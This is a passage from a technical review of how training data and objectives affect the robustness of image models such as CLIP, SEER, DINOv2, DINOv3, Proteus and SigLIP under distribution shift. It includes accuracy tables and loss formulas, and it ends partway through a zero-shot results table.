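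Singh and colleagues warn that they are comparing whole systems. CLIP's images seem to have been more carefully selected than theirs, its final training used a higher resolution, and its developers tuned the wording of its prompts. The comparison also leaves out ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, where captions should help most, so the tie on ImageNetV2 is weak evidence against the argument for captions.

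### A classifier trained on 2.4 million images

A much smaller experiment does include the sketches and renditions. Feuer, Joshi and colleagues (2023) report in *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* that a ResNet-50 trained by ordinary classification on 2.4 million images is about as robust as a CLIP ResNet-50 trained on 400 million. They restricted the task to 100 ImageNet classes and assembled the JANuS dataset from four sources: ImageNet, with over 50,000 extra photos that they checked by hand; OpenImages, a public collection with human-checked labels; and selections from LAION and YFCC.

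The table shows how a ResNet-50's accuracy changed as they added sources. ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A cover only 35 of the 100 classes.

| Training images | Approximate number | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 120,000 | 87.0 | 79.1 | 37.3 | 37.8 | 15.3 |
| ImageNet, OpenImages | 240,000 | 90.4 | 82.9 | 48.9 | 51.5 | 21.3 |
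| ImageNet, LAION | 480,000 | 90.1 | 82.7 | 61.4 | 63.6 | 20.1 |
| All four sources | 1.2 million | 90.8 | 86.3 | 67.8 | 73.1 | 35.0 |
| All four, more YFCC | 2.4 million | 92.7 | 87.7 | 70.0 | 78.0 | 44.9 |

The networks in the second and third rows have almost the same ImageNet accuracy, but the one trained with LAION is 12 points better on both sketches and renditions and slightly worse on ImageNet-A. The comparison is not exact because the network in the third row was trained on twice as many images, but a general benefit from more data should also have improved accuracy on ImageNet-A. The pattern fits the narrower version of the data-diversity explanation, in which varied training data helps on the shifts it resembles.

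Adding more training images alone improves accuracy under shift much less. On the same 100 classes, a ResNet-50 trained on all of ordinary ImageNet averages 50.5% over the four shifted sets, while one trained on about the same number of images from all four sources averages 65.6%. The ImageNet network is more accurate on ImageNet itself (95.6% against 90.8%). Adding the full ImageNet, about ten times as many images, raises the ImageNet network's average under shift only to 53.8%. One of the Instagram-trained ResNet-50 networks of Yalniz and colleagues averages 74% and has an ImageNet accuracy of about 95% on tasks of this size. Changing the training images therefore raised OOD accuracy by more than 20 points with hardly any change in ID accuracy, and fine-tuning on ImageNet had not removed the benefit.

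The small classifier nearly matches CLIP in average accuracy under shift, at 70.2% against 71.8%. (CLIP's figure is an average over ten different sets of 100 classes, so the tasks are not identical.) But CLIP's ImageNet accuracy is 85.2% and the classifier's is 92.7%, so CLIP loses 13 points under shift and the classifier loses 22. CLIP is therefore still ahead by the usual definition of effective robustness. Feuer and colleagues also picked each model's best training checkpoint by its accuracy on the shifted sets, which makes the models they trained themselves look better.

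The other correction is that the classifier in the 2.4-million-image run had no text encoder but learned partly from a model that did. A large CLIP model supplied labels for the training images, and LAION's makers had used CLIP to filter their collection. But good labels help even when they come from a model that was not trained on captions. At 1.2 million images, a run whose missing labels came from a Swin transformer, an image classifier without a text encoder, averaged 65.5% under shift and scored 90.8% on ImageNet. When the labels came from matching class names in the captions, the run averaged 59.4% under shift and scored 87.1% on ImageNet.

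Feuer and colleagues also compared more than 650 existing models. Among those trained on fewer than 400 million images, they found no reliable sign that image-text models were more accurate under distribution shift on the full 1,000-class task, though they did find an advantage for image-text models on their 100-class subset. Above 400 million images, image-text models may be more accurate, but the largest classifiers in the survey were trained on only half as much data as the largest image-text models and had different architectures.

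### Larger models and unmeasured data

ViT-G/14, a vision transformer with 1.8 billion parameters trained on JFT-3B, reaches 90.5% on ImageNet after fine-tuning. Model size seems to account for more of this accuracy than the amount of data does. In the figures that Singh and colleagues collected, a ViT-L/16 with 305 million parameters scores 87.8% when trained on JFT-300M and 88.5% when trained on JFT-3B, a gain of 0.7 points from ten times as many images. ViT-G/14 scores two points higher than the ViT-L/16 trained on the same JFT-3B images.

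A high OOD score from a model with very high ImageNet accuracy would be hard to interpret, because no ordinary ImageNet model is nearly as accurate. The best standard network in Taori and colleagues' collection scores 84.7%, so the baseline above that is extrapolated. At Noisy Student's ImageNet accuracy of 88.3%, Recht and colleagues' straight line predicts 77.8% on ImageNetV2, while Taori and colleagues' logit curve predicts 79.7%. The choice of curve therefore changes ρ by 1.9 points, more than Noisy Student's whole gain. At 90.5% the uncertainty is greater still. ViT-22B, the far larger JFT-trained transformer that Dehghani and colleagues presented in 2023, has the same problem. The SWAG models avoid it when tested without fine-tuning, because their ImageNet accuracy is then well within the range of ordinary models.

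Architecture also complicates matters. Feuer and colleagues report that recent networks trained on ImageNet alone no longer all follow one line relating ImageNet accuracy to accuracy under shift, and that the best ones' gains under shift are out of proportion to their gains on ImageNet. In their controlled runs on JANuS, a ResNet-50 scaled up fourfold had nearly the same accuracy as the standard version on both ordinary and shifted images. At this scale, differences in size within one architecture therefore seem safe to ignore. Switching from a ResNet to a modern transformer may not be safe to ignore, and it usually coincides with a change in training data.

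The Instagram results nevertheless strongly suggest that a model can be robust without captions or a contrastive objective. Hashtag-trained networks show the predicted pattern of small gains on ImageNetV2 and large gains on renditions, and they keep some of it even after fine-tuning. The results do not rule out a benefit from words themselves, since hashtags are also words.

The JFT results are harder to explain by data diversity. JFT is probably far more varied than ImageNet, yet a ResNet-101 trained on it shows no robustness on ImageNetV2, while another network trained on it shows a good deal of robustness on renditions. JFT's images may vary in subject but not in style, or the ResNet-101 may have lost its advantage in fine-tuning. Both explanations are reasonable, but only Google could check them, by counting the renditions in JFT and testing the ResNet-101 before it had seen any ImageNet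 images.

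## Self-supervised models trained on raw and on curated images

Networks trained on hashtags became robust without captions, but hashtags still label what an image shows. Self-supervised training uses neither captions nor hashtags, so it tests whether varied images alone are enough to make a model robust.

The developers of these models also choose whether to train on raw or curated images, and this choice can affect robustness.

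### SEER and a billion random Instagram images

In *Vision Models Are More Robust And Fair When Pretrained On Uncurated Images* (2022), Goyal, Duval and colleagues trained a family of models called SEER on a billion randomly chosen public Instagram images. They excluded images from the European Union for legal reasons and applied no other filter. A sample of 10 million images came from 192 countries.

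SEER uses the SwAV clustering method. Each of its 16,000 clusters has a vector c_k, called a prototype. If z is the embedding of an altered copy of an image, the predicted probability of cluster k is

p_k = exp(z · c_k / τ) / Σ_j exp(z · c_j / τ)

Raw image collections are unbalanced, and a small network might learn only the most common subjects, so Goyal and colleagues trained networks of up to 10 billion parameters.

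They also used SwAV to train one architecture, a convolutional network called RegNet-128Gf with 693 million parameters, on each of three sets of images: the standard ImageNet, the full ImageNet (ImageNet-22k, with 14 million images) and the Instagram images. All the networks in the table were then fine-tuned on the standard ImageNet. Accuracies are in percent.

| Network | Pre-training images | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-A | ObjectNet |
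|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RegNet-128Gf, supervised | ImageNet | 82.1 | 71.3 | 41.0 | 27.7 | 21.6 | 44.1 |
| RegNet-128Gf, SwAV | ImageNet | 82.9 | 71.8 | 42.8 | 32.0 | 28.0 | 44.7 |
| RegNet-128Gf, SwAV | Full ImageNet | 83.9 | 73.3 | 47.8 | 37.9 | 37.8 | 50.0 |
| RegNet-128Gf, SwAV (SEER) | Instagram | 84.5 | 74.7 | 51.0 | 40.2 | 43.6 | 54.3 |
| RegNet-10B, SwAV (SEER) | Instagram | 85.8 | 76.2 | 56.1 | 45.6 | 52.7 | 60.2 |

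The three smaller SwAV networks share the same architecture, objective and fine-tuning images, so they are the cleanest test here of the effect of the pre-training images. Accuracy rises on every shifted set as the pre-training images become more numerous and more varied, but the comparison cannot separate the effect of number from that of variety.

ImageNet accuracy also rises, by 1.6 points between the first and last of these networks, and that alone should improve accuracy under distribution shift. The size of this effect depends on the slope of the baseline. A ResNet-50 scores about 76% on ImageNet and 36.1% on ImageNet-R, and the supervised RegNet scores 82.1% and 41.0%. Between these two, ImageNet-R accuracy rises 0.8 points for each point on ImageNet, which would explain only 1.3 points of the 8.2-point gain. But the slope seems to be much steeper among the best networks. Increasing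 SEER to 10 billion parameters, with the same Instagram images, added 1.3 points on ImageNet and 5.1 on ImageNet-R. At that rate, higher ImageNet accuracy would explain 6.3 points of the gain. The Instagram images therefore add roughly 2 to 7 points of effective robustness on ImageNet-R.

A large ResNet trained with BYOL, another self-supervised method, on the standard ImageNet alone supports the lower end of this range. It reached 83.5% on ImageNet, 47.1% on ImageNet-R and 50.7% on ObjectNet, close to the scores of the SwAV network trained on the full ImageNet. Changing the method and architecture can therefore raise scores about as much as training on ten times more images.

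On ImageNetV2, measured against the line that Recht and colleagues published, self-supervised models had a ρ of 0.0 when trained on the standard ImageNet, 0.4 on the full ImageNet and 1.1 on Instagram images. These values are in the expected order, but the differences between them are barely larger than the sampling error. Fine-tuned networks that learned from Instagram hashtags had a ρ of 1.3 to 1.6, so hashtags made little difference on ImageNetV2.

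Hashtags seem to have made a large difference on renditions. Hashtag-trained networks were among the leaders on ImageNet-R in Taori and colleagues' collection, where the best model's effective robustness (ρ) was 29 points. SEER, whose training ignored the hashtags, gains only 8 points over the SwAV network trained on ImageNet, before adjusting for SEER's higher ImageNet accuracy. This fits the argument that a model needs names to connect drawings with photographs. However, the training images also differed. Mahajan and colleagues chose photos with hashtags for nouns, while SEER used a random sample of everything people post, much of it pictures of themselves.

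Goyal and colleagues considered whether SEER's results might come from better handling of changes in the position and angle of objects. They fitted classifiers to frozen encoders on dSprites, a dataset of simple black-and-white shapes. The Instagram RegNet predicted orientation with 75.9% accuracy and location with 95.5%, compared with 75.2% and 95.7% for the ImageNet SwAV network. They concluded that the content of the training images was a more likely cause. The test rules out little, because flat shapes are a poor substitute for real objects in unusual positions, such as an overturned chair in a kitchen.

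Fine-tuning may have hidden part of the effect, since it tends to reduce effective robustness. It also changed the ranking on ImageNet. With a frozen encoder and a linear probe, SEER's RegNet, trained on Instagram images, scored 76.0%, while the SwAV network trained on ImageNet scored 78.4%. Testing these frozen encoders on ImageNet-R would be a stricter test of the training images' effect, because higher ImageNet accuracy could not explain a lead for SEER.

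### How DINOv2 learns

Oquab, Darcet and colleagues (2023) argued in *DINOv2* that uncurated images limited the performance of self-supervised models. Models such as SEER did well mainly after fine-tuning, but the team wanted an encoder that worked well when frozen.

DINOv2 adds a second, patch-level objective to DINO's self-distillation. In this objective, taken from a method called iBOT, the student receives a picture with some patches hidden and the teacher receives the whole picture. The student must match the teacher's output for each hidden patch i. The loss is

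L = −Σ_k p_t(k) log p_s(k) − Σ_i Σ_k p_t(i, k) log p_s(i, k) + 0.1 · L_KoLeo

where p_t and p_s are the teacher's and student's probabilities over a large set of learned prototypes. The last term keeps embeddings from bunching together:

L_KoLeo = −(1/n) Σ_i log d_i

For a batch of n images, d_i is the distance from image i's embedding to its nearest neighbour in the batch. The term is large when two embeddings are nearly identical. Including it raised accuracy from 85.3% to 85.8% on ImageNet and from 70.6% to 72.8% on ImageNet-A. None of the terms uses text or labels.

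The largest DINOv2 model, ViT-g, has 1.1 billion parameters. The smaller released models were trained by distillation, in which a student network learns to reproduce the outputs of a larger, already trained network.

### How its developers selected LVD-142M

The training set, LVD-142M, contains 142 million images. Oquab and colleagues built it in these steps:

1. They chose collections that people had already curated, to serve as queries. These included the standard and full ImageNet, photographs of landmarks, and smaller sets of cars, food, pets, flowers and street scenes.
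2. They gathered about 1.2 billion images from a crawl of the web, removing exact copies and unsafe content and blurring faces.
3. They removed near-duplicates from this pool, along with anything very similar to images in the datasets they planned to test on. This left 744 million images.
4. They computed an embedding of every image with a self-supervised transformer trained on the full ImageNet, and measured similarity by the cosine between embeddings.
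5. For each query collection of more than a million images, they retrieved the nearest neighbours of every image. They took 4 per image for the full ImageNet and for landmarks, and 32 per image for the standard ImageNet.
6. For smaller collections, they divided the pool into 100,000 clusters and sampled from the clusters that matched more than three of the collection's images, with a limit of one million images per collection.
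7. They added the full ImageNet and two collections of landmarks and street photographs unchanged.

ImageNet and the searches based on it supplied 79% of the images in LVD-142M. The full ImageNet contributed 14.2 million images directly, and searches using its images and the standard training set added another 97.8 million. No step used text, but people built ImageNet by looking for clear pictures of named objects, and the searches retrieved similar pictures. Human labels therefore influenced DINOv2's training data, even though the model never received any labels.

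### Gains under shift and a lag on renditions

The table gives percent accuracy with a linear probe trained on ImageNet. OpenCLIP is an open reproduction of CLIP, trained here on two billion captioned LAION images.

| Model | Training images | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iBOT ViT-L | Full ImageNet | 82.3 | 41.5 | 51.0 | 38.5 |
| DINOv2 ViT-S | LVD-142M | 81.1 | 33.5 | 53.7 | 41.2 |
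| DINOv2 ViT-B | LVD-142M | 84.5 | 55.1 | 63.3 | 50.6 |
| DINOv2 ViT-L | LVD-142M | 86.3 | 71.3 | 74.4 | 59.3 |
| DINOv2 ViT-g | LVD-142M | 86.5 | 75.9 | 78.8 | 62.5 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-G | LAION, with captions | 86.2 | 63.8 | 87.8 | 66.4 |

DINOv2 is far more accurate under distribution shift than iBOT, the best earlier self-supervised model. Oquab and colleagues report gains of 29.6 points on ImageNet-A, 22.1 on ImageNet-R and 23.0 on ImageNet-Sketch. The results in their table imply larger gains for the ViT-g model, of 34.4, 27.8 and 24.0 points respectively.

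Most of this gain comes with higher ImageNet accuracy. iBOT's ImageNet accuracy lies between those of the two smallest DINOv2 models. Interpolating between them suggests that a DINOv2 model with the same ImageNet accuracy as iBOT would get about 57% on ImageNet-R and 44% on ImageNet-Sketch, roughly 6 points more than iBOT on each, and 41% on ImageNet-A, the same as iBOT. DINOv2 is thus somewhat more robust to renditions than iBOT, but by much less than 28 points. The comparison also favors LVD-142M, because the smaller DINOv2 models were distilled from a much larger network and iBOT was not.

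The comparison with OpenCLIP is easier to interpret because the largest models are only 0.3 points apart on ImageNet. DINOv2 is 12.1 points ahead on the difficult photographs in ImageNet-A, but it is behind on renditions, by 9.0 points on ImageNet-R and 3.9 on ImageNet-Sketch.

### Whether the selection explains the lag

DINOv2's training set, LVD-142M, consists mostly of photographs that resemble ImageNet's, whereas renditions are common in LAION. DINOv2 does well on photographs and lags on renditions, as expected if performance depends on familiarity with a style.

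The retrieval method probably favoured photographs too. Liu and colleagues found that a DINO encoder tends to place images with similar colours and styles close together. If the similar encoder used for retrieval did the same, searching for the neighbours of a dog photograph would mostly return photographs. One query collection came from the Metropolitan Museum of Art and brought in some art, but that collection contributed at most a million images, or 0.7% of the total.

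The lack of captions would explain the lag equally well. OpenCLIP was trained on more renditions and also on captions that connected them with photographs, so its lead could come from either or both. The smaller gap on ImageNet-Sketch does not distinguish between these explanations, because recolouring during image-only training could account for it under either one.

Training the same model on raw and on selected images would separate the two. Oquab and colleagues did this with ViT-g in a shorter training run, but their comparison includes only one of the five shifted sets, ImageNet-A. It also includes iNaturalist, which tests species recognition, and Places205, which tests scene recognition, each with its own linear probe.

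| Training images | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | iNaturalist 2021 | Places205 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full ImageNet | 85.9 | 73.5 | 85.6 | 67.0 |
| Full ImageNet without the standard 1,000 classes | 85.3 | 70.3 | 85.1 | 66.5 |
| 142 million random web images | 83.3 | 59.4 | 76.4 | 67.2 |
| LVD-142M | 85.8 | 73.9 | 86.4 | 67.6 |

The extra 128 million images in LVD-142M made almost no difference on ImageNet-A. A network trained on the full ImageNet alone was about 10 points ahead of OpenCLIP, and one trained without the 1,000 classes in the test was also ahead. DINOv2's lead on difficult photographs must therefore come from its training method, ImageNet-like photographs, or both, rather than from the wider variety of LVD-142M.

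Training on random web images instead of LVD-142M made the encoder less accurate but apparently no less robust. Its accuracy was 2.5 points lower on ImageNet and 14.5 points lower on ImageNet-A. Among the three smaller DINOv2 models, each point on ImageNet corresponds to between 6 and 9 points on ImageNet-A, so the expected drop on ImageNet-A is 15 to 22 points. Training on the random images also gave slightly better results than training on the full ImageNet for recognising scenes, but much worse results for recognising species, perhaps because few people photograph subjects such as beetles.

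Selection may explain why DINOv2 lags on renditions, but no evidence yet shows that it does. Counting the renditions in LVD-142M would help, but measuring the ImageNet-R accuracy of the network trained on random web images would be more informative. If that accuracy were higher than the network's ImageNet accuracy predicts, selection would be at least part of the reason for the lag.

A model trained on curated images can outperform one trained on raw images even on geographically varied photographs, where raw data is expected to help. Oquab and colleagues tested DINOv2 (curated) and the largest SEER model (raw) on Dollar Street, a set of photographs of household objects from 54 countries. On pictures from Africa, DINOv2 scored 74.0% and SEER 65.9%, although SEER's training images came from a broad sample of the world's Instagram users. The models also differ in architecture and training objective,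 so the gap does not isolate the effect of the data.

### Web-DINO and Franca

*Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning* (Fan, Tong and colleagues, 2025) compared CLIP models with models trained by DINOv2's method on the same two billion images. The images and their captions came from MetaCLIP, a collection that follows CLIP's original procedure. The CLIP models learned from both images and captions, while the DINOv2-style models, called Web-DINO, learned from the images alone. Models in both families had between 1 and 7 billion parameters and used the same image resolution.

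This comparison provides most of what is needed to test the data-diversity explanation at full scale. Both model families use the same number of the same images and encoders of the same size, but only one family receives text. The images are not entirely independent of language, though, because they were selected for MetaCLIP using their captions. Whether they count as raw depends on the definition. Fan and colleagues describe them as curated, while the DINOv3 paper describes Web-DINO as trained without curation. Nobody chose them for visual similarity to a benchmark, which is the kind of selection that complicates the evidence from DINOv2.

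Fan and colleagues mainly tested how well a language model could answer questions about images using each encoder. CLIP stopped improving at about 3 billion parameters, while Web-DINO kept improving and overtook CLIP's average at 5 billion. Web-DINO also clearly beat MetaCLIP's own model on ImageNet with linear probes. These results show that an encoder can learn a lot from web images without captions, but they are not evidence of robustness, because the language model and the probe both learned from labelled examples of the task.

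Fan and colleagues also trained Web-DINO models of 1, 2 and 3 billion parameters on the standard ImageNet instead of web images. These models did worse on every measure, including ImageNet itself, and did not improve with size. Large self-supervised models apparently need more images, or more varied ones, to benefit from their size. Increasing the share of training images that contain printed text especially improved the reading of documents and charts, which agrees with the narrower version of the data-diversity explanation.

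Venkataramanan, Pariza and colleagues (2025) released the model described in *Franca* with its data and code, so others can examine the training images. Franca's larger versions were trained on 600 million LAION images with what its developers call minimal curation. LAION was filtered with CLIP, so an image-text model still had some influence on the training data. ViT-L also had a short final training stage on a mixture that included ImageNet, but the largest model did not.

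Franca changes DINOv2's objective by clustering images at several levels of detail at once. It divides the embedding into nested slices, the smallest containing only the first sixteenth of the numbers, and gives each slice its own set of clusters. Small slices have few clusters and so learn coarse groups, while the whole embedding learns fine ones. The total loss is the sum over the slices:

L = Σ_j L_j

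where L_j is the usual cross-entropy between student and teacher for slice j.

To isolate the effect of the objective, Venkataramanan and colleagues trained Franca and DINOv2 on the full ImageNet with identical settings. With a ViT-L, Franca scored 84.5% on ImageNet and DINOv2 scored 84.0%. Changing the objective within this family thus has a small effect on ordinary accuracy. They also report that Franca beats the largest DINOv2 model at "OOD detection", which means recognizing that an image does not belong to any known class. A model can do this well without being able to classify a sketch.

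### Selecting for resemblance and for balance in DINOv3

The clearest evidence on image selection comes from DINOv3, a 6.7-billion-parameter model that performs about as well as CLIP's successors on classification. In *DINOv3*, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2026) started with about 17 billion images from public Instagram posts and selected from them in two ways.

DINOv3 selected its training images in two main ways. The first used DINOv2 to embed the images and grouped them into 200 million clusters, then grouped those into 8 million larger ones, and so on up to 25,000 at the fifth level. Sampling evenly across this hierarchy gave about 1.7 billion images in which common subjects no longer crowded out rare ones. The second, also used for DINOv2, retrieved 28.5 million images similar to those in chosen datasets. DINOv3 also added ImageNet-1k, ImageNet-22k and a set of street photographs.

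ImageNet has much more influence on DINOv3 than its size suggests. One training batch in ten consisted only of images from the standard ImageNet. Over a million batches of 4,096 images, that is about 410 million ImageNet images, or 320 passes through that training set, whereas the 1.7 billion balanced images can have appeared only about twice each. DINOv3 is trained with the same combination of losses as DINOv2, followed by a later stage that mainly improves the embeddings of individual patches.

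Siméoni and colleagues compared the selection methods by training the large model for 200,000 batches on the data from each. The table gives linear-probe accuracy in percent.

| Selection from the Instagram pool | Images | ImageNet | ObjectNet | iNaturalist 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.7 billion | 84.8 | 70.3 | 70.1 |
| Balanced by clustering | 1.7 billion | 85.4 | 72.3 | 81.3 |
| Retrieved by resemblance | 139 million | 86.7 | 70.7 | 86.0 |
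| Final mixture | 1.7 billion | 87.2 | 72.8 | 87.0 |

Selecting for resemblance raised ImageNet accuracy by 1.9 points over random selection, but ObjectNet accuracy by only 0.4, which is within sampling error. Selecting for balance raised ImageNet accuracy by 0.6 points and ObjectNet accuracy by 2.0. The balanced model is therefore less accurate than the retrieved one on ImageNet but more accurate on ObjectNet. A model with lower ImageNet accuracy is expected to do worse under shift, so the balanced model has higher effective robustness whatever the exact slope of the baseline.

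The model trained on retrieved images is probably even less robust than the one trained on random images. The two would have equal effective robustness if ObjectNet accuracy normally rose by only about 0.2 points for each point gained on ImageNet, but in Goyal and colleagues' results it rose by 4.5 points as SEER became larger.

This supports the suspicion that choosing ImageNet-like images improves the score on the reference test more than it improves robustness. The retrieved set was also 12 times smaller, which might have limited its variety, but size alone is not enough. A model trained on 1.7 billion random images did slightly worse on ObjectNet than one trained on the 139 million retrieved images. Giving rare subjects more weight did help, which is good evidence that variety, as the developers defined it before testing, helps. But they defined it using DINOv2's embeddings, so ImageNet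 already partly shaped what they counted as a distinct subject.

The comparison includes ObjectNet, which consists of photographs, but leaves out ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. It therefore shows that how training images are selected affects robustness to unusual photographs, but not whether selection accounts for DINOv2's lag on renditions.

### Proteus and robustness learned from ordinary photographs

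In *Accessing Vision Foundation Models via ImageNet-1K*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2024) trained a new network, Proteus, to imitate DINOv2 using only the 1.28 million images of the standard ImageNet. Their result is hard to reconcile with the assumption behind all these comparisons that a model's robustness depends on the images it was trained on.

For each image, the finished DINOv2 model supplies a target, which is its own embedding of that image. The student starts from random weights and learns to produce the same embedding. Its loss has three parts:

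L = ‖P₁(v) − v′‖² + ‖P₂(f) − f′‖² + ‖P₃(m) − m′‖²

Here v and v′ are the student's and teacher's embeddings of the whole image, and f and f′ are their outputs for the image and all its patches. For the third part, the student receives the image with some patches hidden, and its outputs m are trained to match the teacher's outputs m′ for the complete image. P₁, P₂ and P₃ are small layers that convert the student's outputs to the size of the teacher's.

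Zhang and colleagues chose not to use the ImageNet labels. In a test with small networks, conventional distillation with labels reached 82.8% on ImageNet and averaged 78.7% on 12 other classification tasks, while matching whole-image embeddings reached 81.7% and 85.3%. Using the labels apparently made the network more specialized to ImageNet.

The next table compares Proteus with DINOv2 and with DeiT, a transformer trained on labeled ImageNet images with an ordinary ImageNet classifier as its teacher. Accuracies are in percent. Zhang and colleagues tested DINOv2 themselves, so its scores here differ slightly from those above.

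| Student | Teacher | Student's training images | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 ViT-L | DINOv2 ViT-g | LVD-142M | 86.3 | 74.6 | 59.4 | 71.4 |
| Proteus ViT-L | DINOv2 ViT-g | ImageNet | 86.2 | 73.9 | 59.8 | 68.7 |
| Proteus ViT-S | DINOv2 ViT-B | ImageNet | 81.8 | 51.0 | 39.8 | 31.1 |
| DeiT ViT-S | ImageNet classifier | ImageNet | 81.2 | 46.5 | 32.0 | 20.7 |

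The released DINOv2 ViT-L was distilled from ViT-g, so the models in the first two rows have the same teacher and nearly the same architecture. DINOv2 learned from 142 million selected images, and Proteus from less than a hundredth as many. The two models differ by less than a point on ImageNet, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. The larger training set helped only on ImageNet-A, where DINOv2 led by 2.7 points, and by about 3 points with smaller networks. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Proteus had too little training data to match DINOv2 there.

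The models in the last two rows, DeiT and Proteus, had different teachers but were both trained on ImageNet, which contains few sketches or other renditions. Proteus is only 0.6 points ahead of DeiT on ImageNet but 7.8 points ahead on ImageNet-Sketch.

These results contradict the strict form of the data-diversity explanation, in which each set of training images D has a single line β_D. Two networks trained on the same images lie on clearly different lines because their training targets differed. Sharing a teacher also gave two networks almost the same scores, even though they were trained on very different images.

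The explanation can still hold if D covers every image that influenced the model, including those its teacher learned from. This extension is reasonable because the teacher's embedding of a photograph carries much more information than a class label. It reflects how the teacher compares that photograph with everything else it has learned, and a student that reproduces enough embeddings will also reproduce much of the teacher's behaviour on other images. But the extended explanation depends on the model's whole training history, which is often harder to trace than its own training set.

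Zhang and colleagues also showed that the student itself needs little variety in its training images. When they used only 200 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, ImageNet accuracy fell by 1.8 points. When they replaced the whole training set with crops of a single large picture, accuracy fell from 81.8% to 63.7%, which is still high for a network trained on only one scene before its probe was fitted.

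Students also inherit their teachers' strengths. On a test of recognising German traffic signs, CLIP scored 88.2% and DINOv2 73.5%. A student of CLIP scored 87.6% and a student of DINOv2 76.4%, although both had trained on the same ImageNet photographs. A CLIP student receives no captions, but it still depends on language indirectly, because its targets come from a model trained on captions.

Proteus also complicates the familiarity argument. CLIP models trained only on web photographs did badly on renditions, but Proteus does well on them after training on far fewer photographs. Evidently, a network does not need to see many renditions itself if its training targets come from a model that handles them well. Researchers could test whether that model must have seen renditions by training a DINOv2-style teacher on a collection without them, distilling it on ImageNet photographs, and evaluating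 both networks on ImageNet-R.

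## Image-text models from ALIGN to SigLIP 2

CLIP's successors still learn from images and their captions, but their developers changed the source of the images, the loss and how the image encoder is initialized. If the training images determine robustness, models trained on similar images should be about equally robust whichever loss they use. Most developers changed several things at once, so this can be tested on only a few pairs of models.

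### The training recipes

Google's ALIGN used more data to make up for poor captions. In *Scaling Up Visual and Vision-Language Representation Learning With Noisy Text Supervision*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2021) collected 1.8 billion images with their alt text, the description that a web page supplies for an image. OpenAI had built CLIP's dataset around a list of common concepts from Wikipedia, but the ALIGN team kept the natural mix of the web and applied only simple filters, such as dropping any caption shared by more than ten images. With 3 million training pairs each, an encoder trained on ALIGN's noisy data scored 41.3% on a nearest-neighbour version of ImageNet classification, while one trained on a cleaner collection scored 48.7%. Training on 12 million noisy pairs raised the score to 51.4%. ALIGN uses the same softmax loss as CLIP, and its image encoder is an EfficientNet-L2, the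 convolutional network that Noisy Student also used.

*LiT* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2021), short for "locked-image tuning", freezes an image encoder already trained on labeled images and uses CLIP's loss to train a text encoder to match its embeddings. The captions therefore never change the image encoder. One version used private data, with an image encoder trained on JFT-3B and a text encoder trained on 4 billion image-text pairs. A second version used public data, with an image encoder trained on the full ImageNet and a text encoder trained on about 25 million pairs from YFCC and Conceptual Captions.

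EVA-CLIP first trains its image encoder without captions. In this stage, which *EVA* (2022) introduced, the encoder receives an image with some patches hidden and learns to predict the features that a trained CLIP model computes for the hidden patches. *EVA-CLIP* (2023) started ordinary contrastive training from the resulting weights, which made that training faster and more stable. Language still influences the first stage indirectly because the target features come from CLIP, as they do when a student model is distilled from CLIP.

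SigLIP changes the loss. With CLIP's softmax loss, each image has to pick its own caption out of the whole batch, so the loss for one pair depends on every other caption. Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues (2023), in *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training*, replaced this choice with a separate yes-or-no decision for every combination of image and caption:

L = −(1/N) Σ_i Σ_j log( 1 / (1 + exp(−z_ij (t · s_ij + b))) )

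As before, s_ij is the cosine similarity of image i and caption j. The label z_ij is 1 if they are a pair and −1 otherwise. The model learns both the scale t, which corresponds to 1/τ in CLIP's loss, and the offset b. Unlike the softmax loss, this loss needs no sum over the batch inside the logarithm, which saves memory. Both losses treat all other captions in the batch as wrong for an image, even those that fit it.

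The offset b accounts for how rare matches are. A batch of 32,768 pairs contains over a billion combinations, of which only 32,768 are matches. Training starts with t = 10 and b = −10, so an image and caption with a similarity of zero get a match probability of 1/(1 + e¹⁰), or about 0.000045, which is close to the true share of matches, 0.000031. In a small experiment, starting b at −10 instead of 0 raised ImageNet accuracy from 61.7% to 63.0%.

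Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues (2025), in *SigLIP 2*, kept SigLIP's loss and basic architecture and added several other tasks. Throughout training, a text decoder uses the encoder's output to write a caption, to locate the region that a phrase describes, and to describe a given region. For the last fifth of training, SigLIP 2 adds two losses like DINOv2's, one for partial views of an image and one for images with half their patches hidden. The total loss is

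L = L_sigmoid + L_decoder + λ (L_views + 0.25 · L_hidden)

where λ is zero at first and then between 0.25 and 1, depending on the size of the model. The data changed too. Both generations used WebLI, a Google collection of 10 billion images with 12 billion texts in 109 languages, but SigLIP learned only from the English pairs, while SigLIP 2 took a tenth of its pairs from pages in other languages. Tschannen and colleagues also filtered the pairs to reduce social biases, and gave their smallest models extra training on examples that a larger model helped to select.

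Meta's Perception Encoder went back to contrastive training alone. *Perception Encoder* (2025) describes a carefully tuned recipe for training on images, followed by refinement on captioned videos. The model averages 86.6% on a group of ImageNet robustness tests, so high accuracy under distribution shift doesn't require SigLIP 2's extra losses. The average doesn't show whether the model is better at renditions or at unusual photographs. For tasks other than zero-shot classification and retrieval, the model's most useful embeddings come from its middle layers instead of the last one.

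AIMv2, which Fini, Shukor and colleagues presented in 2024, learns from images and captions without a contrastive loss. Its image encoder passes its output to a decoder, which predicts the image patch by patch and then the caption word by word. The loss adds the error in the predicted patches to the cross-entropy of the predicted words. AIMv2 cannot do zero-shot classification without an added text encoder like LiT's. Tschannen and colleagues found that SigLIP 2 beat a similar-sized AIMv2 when each was used as the vision encoder for a language model, but they were testing transfer rather than robustness.

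### Zero-shot scores

The table gives zero-shot accuracy in percent. The second column lists the image encoder, its parameter count in millions (M) and the width of its input in pixels. Dashes mark missing figures.

| Model | Image encoder | Image-text pairs | Loss | ImageNet | V2 | R | Sketch | A | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | ViT-L/14, 303M, 336 | 400 million, private | Softmax | 76.2 | 70.1 | 88.9 | – | 77.2 | 72.3 |
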